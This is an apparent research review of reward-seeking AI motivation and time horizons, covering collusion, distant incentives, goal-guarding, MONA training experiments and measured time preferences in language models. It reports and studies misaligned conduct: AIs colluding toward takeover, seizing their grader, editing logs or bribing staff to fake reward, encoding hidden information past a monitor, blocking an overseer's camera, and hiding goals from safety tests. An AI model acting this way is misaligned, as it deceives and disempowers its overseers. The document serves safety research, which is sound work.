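Redwood Research still considers collusion between selfish actions quite plausible. In its later essay on the risks, it expects that AIs would find some way to pool their efforts if they needed to do so to take over. It calls the analysis behind both judgements inherently speculative. The incentive problems would probably make cooperation unreliable, but they aren't a firm reason to think it would never happen.

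### Promises from someone with larger aims

An outsider, such as a person seeking power or an AI instance with long-term goals, could offer to pay the helpers. Redwood Research thinks such offers could be a crucial part of how AIs eventually collude. Most instances might want only their own reward, while an occasional ambitious one promises it to them in return for help. Redwood expects the promise to be credible if the AIs looked capable of taking over, because keeping it would take so few resources.

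Even if an AI could easily keep a promise, it would still need a reason to do so. An ambitious AI may have one, since it might want more help later and would then benefit from a reputation for keeping its promises. In a relay of on-episode reward-seekers, the AI in the final episode lacks this reason because no episodes follow. So a takeover that looks hard for purely selfish AIs to organise could be easier if one participant cares about the long term.

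In its essay on satisfying cheap preferences, Redwood Research compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog. Hunger can make the dog more obedient, but only while obeying the trainer seems the best way to get food. A hungry dog is less likely to help if there is spilled food nearby. Similarly, a short horizon can help when a rival promises to pay the AI later, but it doesn't protect against a rival who can pay immediately.

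### Reward given long afterwards

Someone might also reward an AI long after it has acted. Alex Mallen considers this case in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, which Redwood Research published in February 2026. Mallen's main worry is that developers can't control these distant incentives. They can set the reward in training and deployment fairly tightly, but they can't stop a competing nation, for example, from announcing that it will later reward AIs that helped it. An AI that responded to such offers might behave like a schemer even though nothing had gone wrong in its training.

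The payer might never need to contact the AI. Redwood Research suggests that whoever ends up in power will probably spend at least a little on rewarding past behaviour they like. An AI might anticipate this and try to please the likely winner. Redwood calls this plausible but quite uncertain, and thinks the idea would be especially salient to AIs doing high-stakes work, where many outsiders would want to influence them.

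The AI may not respond to distant incentives, since only local ones shaped it during training. Mallen answers that distant payers will probably avoid asking for anything that conflicts with immediate reward, so distant incentives might take over when the immediate ones are relatively weak. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* similarly distinguishes responsiveness that lowers immediate reward, which training tends to remove, from responsiveness that does not, which training does not select against.

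The same post lists what an AI would need before a distant payer could influence it. The AI would have to understand its situation well, work out that someone else might control its reward, reason about what that party wanted, and care about reward beyond the current episode. The last condition is too strict, because reward for the current episode can arrive years after the episode ends.

The table compares two late payments, one that raises the current episode's score five years from now and one that rewards different copies of the AI next week.

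| What the AI cares about | Higher score for this episode in five years | Reward for other copies next week |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for this episode, whenever it comes | Counts | Does not count |
| Reward for this episode within 30 days | Does not count | Does not count |
| Reward for all copies, whenever it comes | Counts | Counts |
| Reward for all copies within 30 days | Does not count | Counts |

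A payment promised for later can therefore motivate an AI whose concern for reward is limited only by episode, but not an AI with calendar-time myopia if the payment comes after its time limit. Redwood Research speculates that reward-seekers without calendar-time myopia might in effect behave like schemers, because they expect future AIs to take over and reward them for having helped.

With gradual discounting at γ = 0.99 per day, a reward five years away has a weight of about 10⁻⁸. If the AI instead discounted per step and spent those years in storage, the reward would keep almost all its value.

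Redwood Research thinks that rewarding AIs for the long-term results of their work could make the work more useful, but warns that it might make the AIs easier for outsiders to manipulate.

### Rewards inside a simulation

In a more speculative scenario, even an AI with calendar-time myopia could have a reason to work towards takeover. Redwood Research attributes the scenario to Carlsmith, who noted that a myopic AI might believe it was in a simulation run by a future AI that had already taken over. The future AI would have designed the simulation to reward the myopic AI for working towards takeover. The simulation might run decades from now, but the reward would come within the current episode, only minutes after the action as measured by the simulated AI's clock.

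Suppose helping lowers an AI's reward by 0.05 if it is in the real world, and raises its reward from 0 to 1 if it is in such a simulation. Helping is worthwhile if the AI thinks the chance of being in the simulation is above about 4.8%. If helping lowers its real-world reward by only 0.001, the threshold is about 0.1%. Making the AI less patient doesn't change either threshold.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work. Other simulators might reward the opposite behaviour. If the AI thought there was a 3% chance of a simulation that rewarded takeover and a 2% chance of one that equally rewarded loyalty to its developers, the two would mostly cancel out, and a loss of 0.05 in the real world would be enough to deter it. The future AI also faces the hitchhiker's problem. By the time it could run the simulation, it would already have won, and rewarding simulated AIs would not change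 how it won. It would need some other reason to reward them, such as a disposition to keep commitments after they had stopped being useful.

Redwood Research suggests trying to train AIs to respond only to incentives that their developers administer. One proposal is to train copies of an AI in situations that look identical but have reward functions designed by different people, convince the AI of this, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' reward. Developers could also make their continued control look likely and desirable to the AI, mainly by giving it most of what it wants. Redwood is more wary of making an AI falsely confident that the developers will stay in control, because this could make it worse at strategic work. It thinks this approach might be useful mainly for monitors.

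## What time horizon training gives a model

A reward-seeker's time horizon, if it has one, comes from training. The discount factor γ that the developer sets in the reinforcement learning algorithm is a poor guide to the separate γ that describes how much the trained agent discounts future reward.

### The discount factor in the training code

Suppose a developer trains a model using policy gradients with a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step. When a reward arrives, an action from 20 steps earlier gets only about 12% of the credit that the latest action gets. Training therefore strengthens behaviors more slowly when their rewards come later. But γ is not part of the model's input, and training doesn't require the model to end up preferring early reward to late reward.

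Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes this point about reward in general. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button if it later works out what the button does, because nothing it did in training was aimed at getting the button pressed.

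Turner argues that training selects for anything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about that.

Turner limits the essay to policy gradient methods that learn no explicit model of the world. He expects very capable agents to care somewhat about reward, as a secondary value. Language models may also be a special case, because they have read a great deal about reinforcement learning before they get their first reward, and Turner had not analysed what difference this makes. Cotra thinks such a model might start maximising reward almost immediately, as she writes in the *Appendices* to the story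 of Magma and Alex.

The first premise of the short-horizon argument is that the AI wants reward. Even if we accept this, Turner's reasoning still applies to how far ahead the AI wants it. Suppose that finishing sooner brings a higher discounted return in every training task. A model that cares less about later reward will finish quickly, but so will one that has learned to dislike long answers, and one that wants full marks on every task it will ever do and has learned that slow work loses marks. Training would reinforce all three in the same way. Inferring a short horizon from a low γ therefore means inferring what the model wants from what training reinforces, which is the inference Turner criticises.

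### How developers train language models

With language models, developers can avoid discounting altogether. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a report on an open-source project that trained a language model to reason, gives its settings in full. For each question the model writes several answers, and a fixed rule gives each answer a reward. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward to expect from any point s in an answer. At each token it computes how much better things turned out than expected:

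δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The credit for a token is δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ is a second setting that controls how much later surprises count. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* sets both γ and λ to 1. The intermediate estimates then cancel out, and if the only reward comes at the end, what remains is

credit for token t = final reward − V(sₜ)

The first token of the answer gets the same share of the final reward as the last. This is useful in practice because, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 per token, the first token of a 10,000-token answer would get less than 0.005% of the final reward.

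Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same kind of training in general terms. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with no reward along the way. Without discounting, the expected return is the chance of a correct answer. They set γ slightly below 1 to encourage shorter answers. They prove that if a model has a finite set of strategies and γ is close enough to 1, the best strategy under discounting has the highest possible chance of success and, among strategies with that chance, the shortest successful answers. If γ is too low, a quick guess can have a higher expected return than a slower, more reliable answer. For example, when γ is below 0.9, a 90% chance of success beats certain success one step later. In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounting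 made answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy.

Ayoub and colleagues trained a language model with a discount factor, but it would be odd to call the resulting model impatient. They apply the discount only to reasoning tokens, and they note that in this setting it is equivalent to a small penalty for each step. A model could learn from this to use fewer reasoning tokens, but it would not learn how much to value outcomes a year away.

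The settings that large laboratories use are harder to know. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper about a method for training short-sighted agents, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) say that they trained a Gemini model with policy gradients but cannot share the proprietary details. But if a laboratory gives one undiscounted reward at the end of each episode, its training doesn't support the version of the second premise in which concern for reward fades gradually. Any limit on how far ahead the model cares about reward then has to come from the episode.

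### Why concern might stop at the end of the episode

Carlsmith's main reason to expect an episode limit is that training never directly pushes a model to care about anything after the episode, and penalises it whenever caring about later things reduces its reward now. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. If its goal is for the problem to be solved, it might calculate that the five minutes are better spent writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it within a century. The letter would get a bad score, and training would weaken whatever led the model to write it.

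Developers can apply this pressure deliberately. If they suspect that a model wants gold coins for all time when it should want them only in the current episode, they can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it does, it may turn down the offer in order to keep its real goal.

When episodes affect each other, training may also put some pressure on a model to care only about its own score. The 2026 essay that expects copies of a beyond-episode reward-seeker to cooperate in a takeover discusses several such cases. A model that cares about other episodes may lie in a separately rewarded confession and so lose the confession's reward. If many copies work on the same codebase and each is scored on its own part, a copy that stops to help another will score worse. A copy that tries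 to tamper with the training setup to benefit later episodes wastes effort in its own episode, and a monitor may catch it.

But these pressures exist only where episodes interact. In ordinary training on problems with checkable answers, one episode usually has no effect on another, so a model that seeks reward across all episodes behaves exactly like one that seeks it only in the current episode. According to the essay, beyond-episode reward-seeking could therefore survive such training without the model needing to hide anything.

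### Where longer goals could come from

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a model to acquire beyond-episode goals. In both, the model "plays the training game", meaning it works out what training rewards and does that.

A model might first acquire a long-term goal for unrelated reasons. For example, it might learn to want gold coins without being trained to stop wanting them when the episode ends. Later, it might realise that scoring well now will get it more coins in the long run. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously because goals don't come with time limits by default. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal to learn, and a model that had only five minutes to work on the problem won't necessarily stop caring about it when the time is up.

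Alternatively, training might create the long-term goal because the goal leads the model to earn more reward. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity during the episode, and doing so lowers its reward. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity over centuries, it might decide to score well now to survive training. Its reward would then go up, so gradient descent could lengthen its horizon. Carlsmith doubts that this is easy, because gradient descent works by tiny changes, each of which has to improve the reward. He compares the model to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to the man's brain would make him care chiefly about the distant future. But Carlsmith does not rule it out, since people's intuitions about what small steps can reach have been wrong before, as with the evolution of the eye.

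The second route seems less likely to affect a model that already wants reward on the current episode. It is trying to get the highest score it can, so a longer horizon would not make it try harder. The first route is more worrying. A model that wants a high score could easily fail to learn that only the current episode's score matters, because the distinction may never have come up in training.

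Time limits are also hard to learn precisely. Carlsmith defines an episode as a period of calendar time, but a model in training may instead keep track of tokens or clicks, and training can pause for a week without the model noticing. A model that learns to finish its tasks within 100 clicks might take six months to do so in deployment if it spends most of that time waiting for people to reply. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that extend past the episode somewhat more likely. A model might also settle on a longer-term goal when it reflects on a jumble of shorter-term ones, as some people do after studying ethics. But he points out that plenty of reflective people still choose to focus on the near future.

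The 2026 essay adds a reason specific to reward-seekers. A model may not think of itself as one episode, because its training text refers to each AI model by a single name and developers train it to have a consistent character across conversations. If it comes to want reward for itself, "itself" may mean every copy with its weights, or even every model with the same name. The essay offers one piece of evidence, which it calls weak. Researchers had built a model to exhibit reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its designers did not want. When they asked it to write a prompt for a classifier to detect this behaviour, it reasoned about how to make the classifier subtly worse, even though nobody would use the classifier on that episode.

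A beyond-episode reward-seeker whose training did penalise its concern for other episodes might learn to hide that concern. The essay calls this goal-guarding. The model gives up some reward in other episodes now so that training doesn't change its goal. The essay gives three obstacles to this. First, the model may be too short-sighted in calendar time to care whether training changes its goal. Second, the change from wanting reward for all copies to wanting it for one episode may be small, so training could make it before the model learns to resist. Third, the model has constant opportunities to act on its goal during training. An AI that wants paperclips can't get many during training, so it may as well wait, but a beyond-episode reward-seeker can always get a little more reward for another episode, and each time it does, training has another chance to remove the motive.

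On the other hand, a goal-guarding model would try to look good in its developers' safety tests, while an on-episode reward-seeker gains nothing from being deployed. Developers who discard the models that fail may therefore keep more goal-guarding models. Reward-seekers also have to understand their graders, so they already have much of the knowledge that goal-guarding requires.

For models that developers will deploy in the near future, the essay tentatively puts 55% on on-episode reward-seekers, 25% on beyond-episode reward-seekers that guard their goals, and 20% on beyond-episode reward-seekers that don't. These are shares of reward-seekers and don't measure how likely a model is to be one. The main reasons it gives for favouring on-episode reward-seekers are that near-future models will probably be bad at goal-guarding, that their sense of self is easy to change, and that at least some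 training episodes will interact. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single conversation.

These judgements come from one essay, which also says that beyond-episode motives could still displace on-episode ones after training. Even if we accept the judgements, the odds that the episode limit exists at all are only slightly better than even. That is a weak basis for a safety argument, and only tests on the finished model could strengthen it much.

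### Short-sighted learners that acted for the long term

Experiments with very simple learners give some evidence on whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round and one that always defects gets −0.5, but defecting gives a higher reward in any single round. An agent trained with γ = 0 should therefore defect, and agents trained with a simple policy gradient almost always did.

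The experimenters then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Each learner still trained with γ = 0. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for reward later.

Krueger and colleagues found two causes. The first is that the outer loop can evaluate learners over a longer period than the learners consider. They tested this with a different outer loop that summed reward over several rounds, and cooperation appeared only when the sum covered more than one round. The second cause operates even if the outer loop counts a single round. Agents that cooperate now are usually collecting the benefit of their own earlier cooperation, so selection favours them. The same correlation is behind the Q-learning result that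 Carlsmith cites.

The Q-learning result was less robust than the figure of almost 90% giving might suggest. Only 10 of 30 runs ended with the agent cooperating most of the time. To get even those, Krueger and colleagues had to give each agent an invented memory of defecting and being worse off, and start the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect. But in the runs that did produce the unwanted cooperation, it persisted when they extended training from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

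They also simulated a news recommender that chose articles for ten types of user and tried to predict what each would click on. Showing an article made users of that type more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The recommender could therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users. Population-based training made its accuracy rise faster, and made the mix of users and their interests change faster too. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way had changed their users more than equally accurate ones that weren't.

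A remedy called context swapping worked in the simple games. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner benefits from its investments. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, except that with ten learners and replacement after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not help with the recommender.

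None of these learners wanted anything in the sense that a reward-seeker does, and the policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number. The experiments are still a warning that a model's horizon depends on the whole process that selects it, and γ is only one setting in that process. A laboratory that trains several versions of a model, watches how they do over a month of use and builds the next model from the best one is also running an outer loop. This loop is much weaker, because it involves only a handful of choices, while the experiments had many rounds of replacement among up to 1,000 learners. But its horizon is a month even if every training episode lasts ten minutes.

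### Pressures towards longer horizons

Developers want AIs that can do long jobs, and one way to get them is to train on long episodes. Carlsmith considers a model trained on month-long episodes, which penalise it for ignoring consequences up to a month away. He notes that a month is still very different from a trillion years, since no training on Earth can penalise a model for neglecting distant galaxies. Still, he suspects that long episodes make open-ended goals somewhat more likely, because they get a model used to thinking about distant consequences and make it better at predicting them, and a longer-term goal could use those habits and skills. He admits that part of this is a hazy intuition that he can't justify.

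Training on full-length episodes is too slow for very long tasks. A company that wants an AI to maximise its profits over a year can't run many year-long trials. It could instead reward the AI soon after each action, based on how much the action seems likely to help profits later. Carlsmith points out that if this works as intended, the developers will have deliberately created a goal that extends beyond the episode. That goal may also differ somewhat from the one they intended, because predictions are noisy. An evaluator might correctly foresee that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it does to everyone else.

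The horizon of a model's goals is different from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates as a measure of ability. A model with a time horizon of 20 hours would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. It might finish such a task in 40 minutes and care only about the score it gets at the end. The two horizons are connected, though, since developers will probably use longer episodes to train models that can handle longer jobs.

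Training on work done in deployment could give a model a long or a short time horizon, depending on how developers assign reward. Redwood Research warned that crediting each action with its contribution to the whole deployment could stretch a model's episode to months. If developers instead score each subtask separately, because that gives clearer feedback on particular actions, training will favour a shorter horizon. Developers will probably choose between these methods based on efficiency.

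Punishing misbehaviour later might select for patience. In the *Appendices*, Cotra lists ways Alex might cheat within the computer systems that record its reward. It could edit the log of its actions before people review it, change the evaluators' website so that a thumbs-down is recorded as a thumbs-up, or bribe an employee. She thinks Alex might cheat in these ways if it cares about short-term reward. If it cares about something longer-term, it might hold back because people may find out later and replace the reward with a large negative number.

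Suppose honest work earns 0.8 and cheating earns 1, but there is a 30% chance that an audit next month will change the cheat's score to −1. A model that cares only about today's score will cheat. A model that cares about its final score will work honestly, because cheating has an expected final score of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. Training on the audited scores therefore discourages the first model's behaviour but not the second's. Cotra predicts that Alex would come to maximise "the final reward that ends up recorded", after all revisions.

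This is a good argument against expecting calendar-time myopia to survive where audits are common, but a less convincing one for expecting a model to care about reward no matter how far off it is. A model that looks ahead as far as the usual audit date will do as well as one that looks ahead forever, so developers who finish their audits within a week would be selecting for about a week of patience. The model could also remain an on-episode reward-seeker, since the audit changes the score for the same episode. Or the training might teach it not to cheat, though Cotra doubts this.

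### The argument over a bounded time T

A commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that sneaky power-seeking must pay off within some bounded time T. In reply, the post's author denied that the delays in an agent's past rewards set any such limit on how far ahead it plans. The author was thinking mainly about future AIs that learn more like a human brain does, by building a model of the world and using it to plan. People can imagine a plan that would take decades, find its consequences attractive, and pursue it. The author's ten-year-old son, for example, has a 30-year career plan.

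The boy is a fair counterexample to the claim that an agent trained on short delays can't have long-term goals. His case doesn't show how common such goals would be in AIs, and he probably isn't a reward-seeker either, since he wants the career. The commenter's argument is strongest for an AI that wants only the score on the current episode, because the time limit is then part of what it wants. The argument is weaker for an AI that has learned to want something that usually came with the score, as Turner would expect.

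The author and the commenter disagreed less about today's language models. In a footnote, the author says that, as far as they know, training on problems with checkable answers has kept the model "in a box" during each episode, without access to the real world. The author thinks features like this are helping to limit the damage, but that developers may abandon them to get more capable models. The commenter agreed that a setup meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones as well, but objected to treating that possibility as proof that the approach was doomed. The author accepted this, and said the main objection to short-sighted training was that it would make AIs less capable.

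### MONA, a method for training on one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to stop reward hacks that take several steps, including hacks that no overseer would notice.

Developers first divide a task into steps, such as one message or one request to a website. After each step, an overseer judges how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what actually happens. Training then reinforces the step using only that approval and any immediate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action in state sᵢ that maximises

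r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

while MONA chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. This is the same as setting γ to 0 and adding a forecast. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer.

Suppose the coding AI had been trained this way, with each day as a step. On the first day of its week-long takeover, it would do no useful work. Later reward could make up for that day under ordinary training with long episodes, but under MONA the AI's actions that day would have to win approval on their own merits. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a general version of this. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current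 state and the current step's reward and approval.

#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. It got reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the problem properly. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could easily pass. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a hidden set of better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the hidden tests. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed reward for the code back to the writing of the tests.

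In the second experiment, the same model assessed loan applications by first rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality, then deciding from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described one Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, but described the same finances with more doubt for an otherwise identical English applicant. The monitor detected almost none of this, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the model's decisions, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

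The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode after the first box unless the agent has pushed a box in front of it, which lets the agent score twice. The researchers varied how many steps of future reward the agent was trained to maximize. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent delivered one box and stopped. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it did well at some horizon without blocking the camera.

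*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from DeepMind's released data for a neural network version of this task. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

#### Where the approval comes from

That near-perfect result relied on approval computed from a policy already known to behave well. Heath instead used approval from simple classifiers trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or cheating. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns against reading much into this. The runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has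 little chance to cheat. So the result shows that mediocre approval can make an agent useless, but not whether the agent would stay safe once it had learned the task.

Approval can also bring the cheating back if it depends on outcomes. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by how good a decision a frozen copy of a model made after reading it. The agent soon learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this influenced the frozen copy. If the overseer based approval on how the real task turned out, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues think the best compromise will often be for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next.

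#### What MONA costs, and what it leaves open

Training with MONA makes a model lose some ability. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. MONA is designed to avoid plans that people can't understand, which rules out good ones as well as bad ones. It can still do better than copying an expert, since choosing the best single step according to the expert's own forecasts is never worse than doing what the expert would do. With perfect forecasts, it would be as good as ordinary training. But its measured reward will usually be lower, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, because people can still detect and correct their cheating.

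Developers can also compromise by training on reward from the next M steps and relying on approval for anything further ahead. A longer horizon usually brings more reward and more risk, but not always. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a different path and loses 91.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Choosing the step size is therefore part of the method, and a more capable AI needs smaller steps because it could do more damage in each one. The agent also has a reason to make its overseer approve of the current step, even by manipulating it.

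MONA also doesn't guarantee that the model will have only short-term goals. It removes a reason for training to produce long-term schemes, but a model could already have a longer-term goal from earlier training, or acquire one by accident. Turner's point applies here too, because setting γ to 0 changes what training reinforces, and developers can only hope that the model's goals will follow. MONA makes short-term goals more likely, because it doesn't reinforce early steps for their later results, whereas training on long episodes does so constantly. But like any early credit for signs of progress, approval for collecting passwords would lead even a short-horizon model to collect them.

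### Long-range forecasts from a short-horizon model

A model that cares only about the next month is safer in some ways, but it won't try hard at a question that takes three months to settle. Arun's chain of monthly forecasts is a way around this. Each forecast predicts the next one, and only the last has to match reality. The scheme resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method that trains each estimate to match the one after it:

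V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In the election example, V(s) is the August forecast, V(s′) is the September forecast, and α is the size of the correction. There is no reward r along the way, and γ is 1, so the value of an accurate forecast passes back through the chain without shrinking. Because the developers' formula already gives later outcomes full weight, the model does not need to be patient itself.

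We can expect honest answers because each forecaster gains by correcting the previous one's mistakes. If the August model could foresee an error in the September model's answer, the September model could usually foresee it too, and would lose reward by making it. The best policy at every stage is therefore to predict the actual result. Arun hopes that explaining this to a capable model would be enough to get honest answers, even before any training on the scheme.

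Shared biases are a problem because they add up. Suppose every forecast is three percentage points more optimistic than what the model expects to see next. October's forecast will be three points too high, September's six and August's nine. Training would reduce this bias, since each forecast misses the next one by a visible three points and the model loses reward for it. Insufficient knowledge about elections causes a different kind of error, which enters once, at the end, and does not grow with the length of the chain.

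The scheme also depends on the model's forecasts not changing the outcome. Arun imagines several AI laboratories asking the model whether their competitors will stay cautious for the next six months. The model predicts that they won't. Each laboratory reads this, concludes that it can't wait, and speeds up, which makes the forecast come true. Using the forecasts as a target for training other AIs would also be risky, since those AIs could learn to tamper with whatever the developers measure at the end.

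Most importantly, the model has to believe that its developers will still control its rewards when the question resolves. If they asked it to forecast an AI takeover, it might expect misaligned AIs to control its rewards by then, and give whatever answer it thought those AIs would like. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for questions that will resolve well before any takeover. Developers could instead ask about early signs of a takeover, such as whether their safeguards will start to fail, as long as they would still have time to reward the last forecaster for an accurate answer.

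## Measured time preferences in language models

Offering a finished model choices is a more direct way to find out how far ahead it looks. Several research groups have done this with questions about money. Separately, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have measured how strongly models follow their graders. None of these studies combines the two, so none measures how a model values its own reward over time.

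### From choices to a discount curve

Economists and psychologists measure time preference, meaning how someone trades earlier outcomes against later ones, by offering people a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Suppose someone prefers $100 today to $140 in 100 days, but would wait for $160. They probably value about $150 in 100 days as much as $100 today, so the delay multiplies the value of money by 100/150, or about 0.67. Researchers repeat this with other delays and see which formula best fits the resulting weights. With t in days, this person's k is 0.005 if they discount hyperbolically, with weight 1/(1 + kt), and their γ is about 0.996 if they discount exponentially, with weight γ^t.

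In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered language models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's choices to estimate the delayed sum at which it would choose each option equally often. The resulting discount weights for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lay close to a hyperbolic curve and far from an exponential one. Across models, the hyperbolic fit got better and the exponential fit got worse as general ability increased.

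Mazeika and colleagues left models without a consistent discount curve out of the main analysis. The trend therefore describes only models with a consistent curve and doesn't show how common such models are. They also infer from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone doesn't establish this, because a hyperbolic discounter with a large discount parameter k can still be very impatient.

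### What the shape changes

If an AI discounts its reward hyperbolically with k = 0.005 a day, a payoff ten years away keeps about 5% of its weight, compared with about one part in 80 million under exponential discounting that starts at the same rate.

This difference hardly matters for a short plan. The coding AI's week-long takeover of its grader would break even on day 38 under either curve, only three days later than without discounting.

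Over decades, the two curves lead to very different behaviour. The exponential discounter values full reward forever the same as 200 days of full reward now, and everything after the tenth year contributes about a fifth of a second to that total. It would give up practically nothing to keep its grader safe for longer than a decade. The hyperbolic discounter values the reward between the tenth and twentieth years alone at about 133 days of full reward now, so it would put a lot of effort into making sure nobody could interrupt it in year 15.

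### Patience that depends on the question

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave four models a 27-choice questionnaire that psychologists use with people. One choice is between $20 today and $55 in a week, and taking the $20 implies a k above 0.25 a day. The table gives the estimates of k and the sum in 100 days that would be worth as much as $100 today.

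| Who answered | k per day | Worth $100 today |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $116 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $125 |
| Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin patient | 0.0041 | $141 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | $230 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $350 |

On these figures, the models are about three to eight times as patient as ordinary people. Even a human discount rate (k = 0.013) would not make the coding AI safe, because it would make up for what it lost by taking over in about six weeks.

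But the models' patience largely disappeared when the researchers changed the method. They kept the immediate payment and the delay from each question, but varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point at which the model would switch. With this method, Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an average k of 0.076, about 30 times its questionnaire result and six times the human one. Its median k was lower, at 0.018. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the search found a switching point in only 8 of the 27 questions.

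Letting the models reason first did not reliably help. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, reasoning that immediate money can be useful. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin patient, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, reasoning that the delay might help with impulse control. Qwen3-4B also chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but switched to the later sum when it rose to $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now.

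In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models require a larger premium for a longer wait, the most basic feature of discounting. They offered models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families a choice between up to $80 now and up to $85 later, with delays of one week to six months. A second set of choices used smaller sums and shorter delays. They then estimated how the chance of choosing the later payment depended on the delay and the premium.

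Most of the models did not show the expected pattern. In the curves fitted for Qwen3-4B, the required premium fell as the wait grew longer. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern most clearly, but turning its step-by-step reasoning on or off changed the premiums it required. Reasoning made models more consistent in the study's other tests of rational choice, so choices involving time seem to be a particular weakness.

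A questionnaire produces a value of k even for a model that has no stable attitude to delay. The other two tests suggest that Qwen3-4B's k of 0.0025 does little to predict its choices elsewhere, even though the model scored 89% for consistency on the 27 questions, not far below the 96% for people.

GPT-4o also gives conflicting results. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, showed 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first question where they would wait. The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. GPT-4o's answers to the same list varied, and it sometimes discounted more heavily when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer every time, whatever the instructions.

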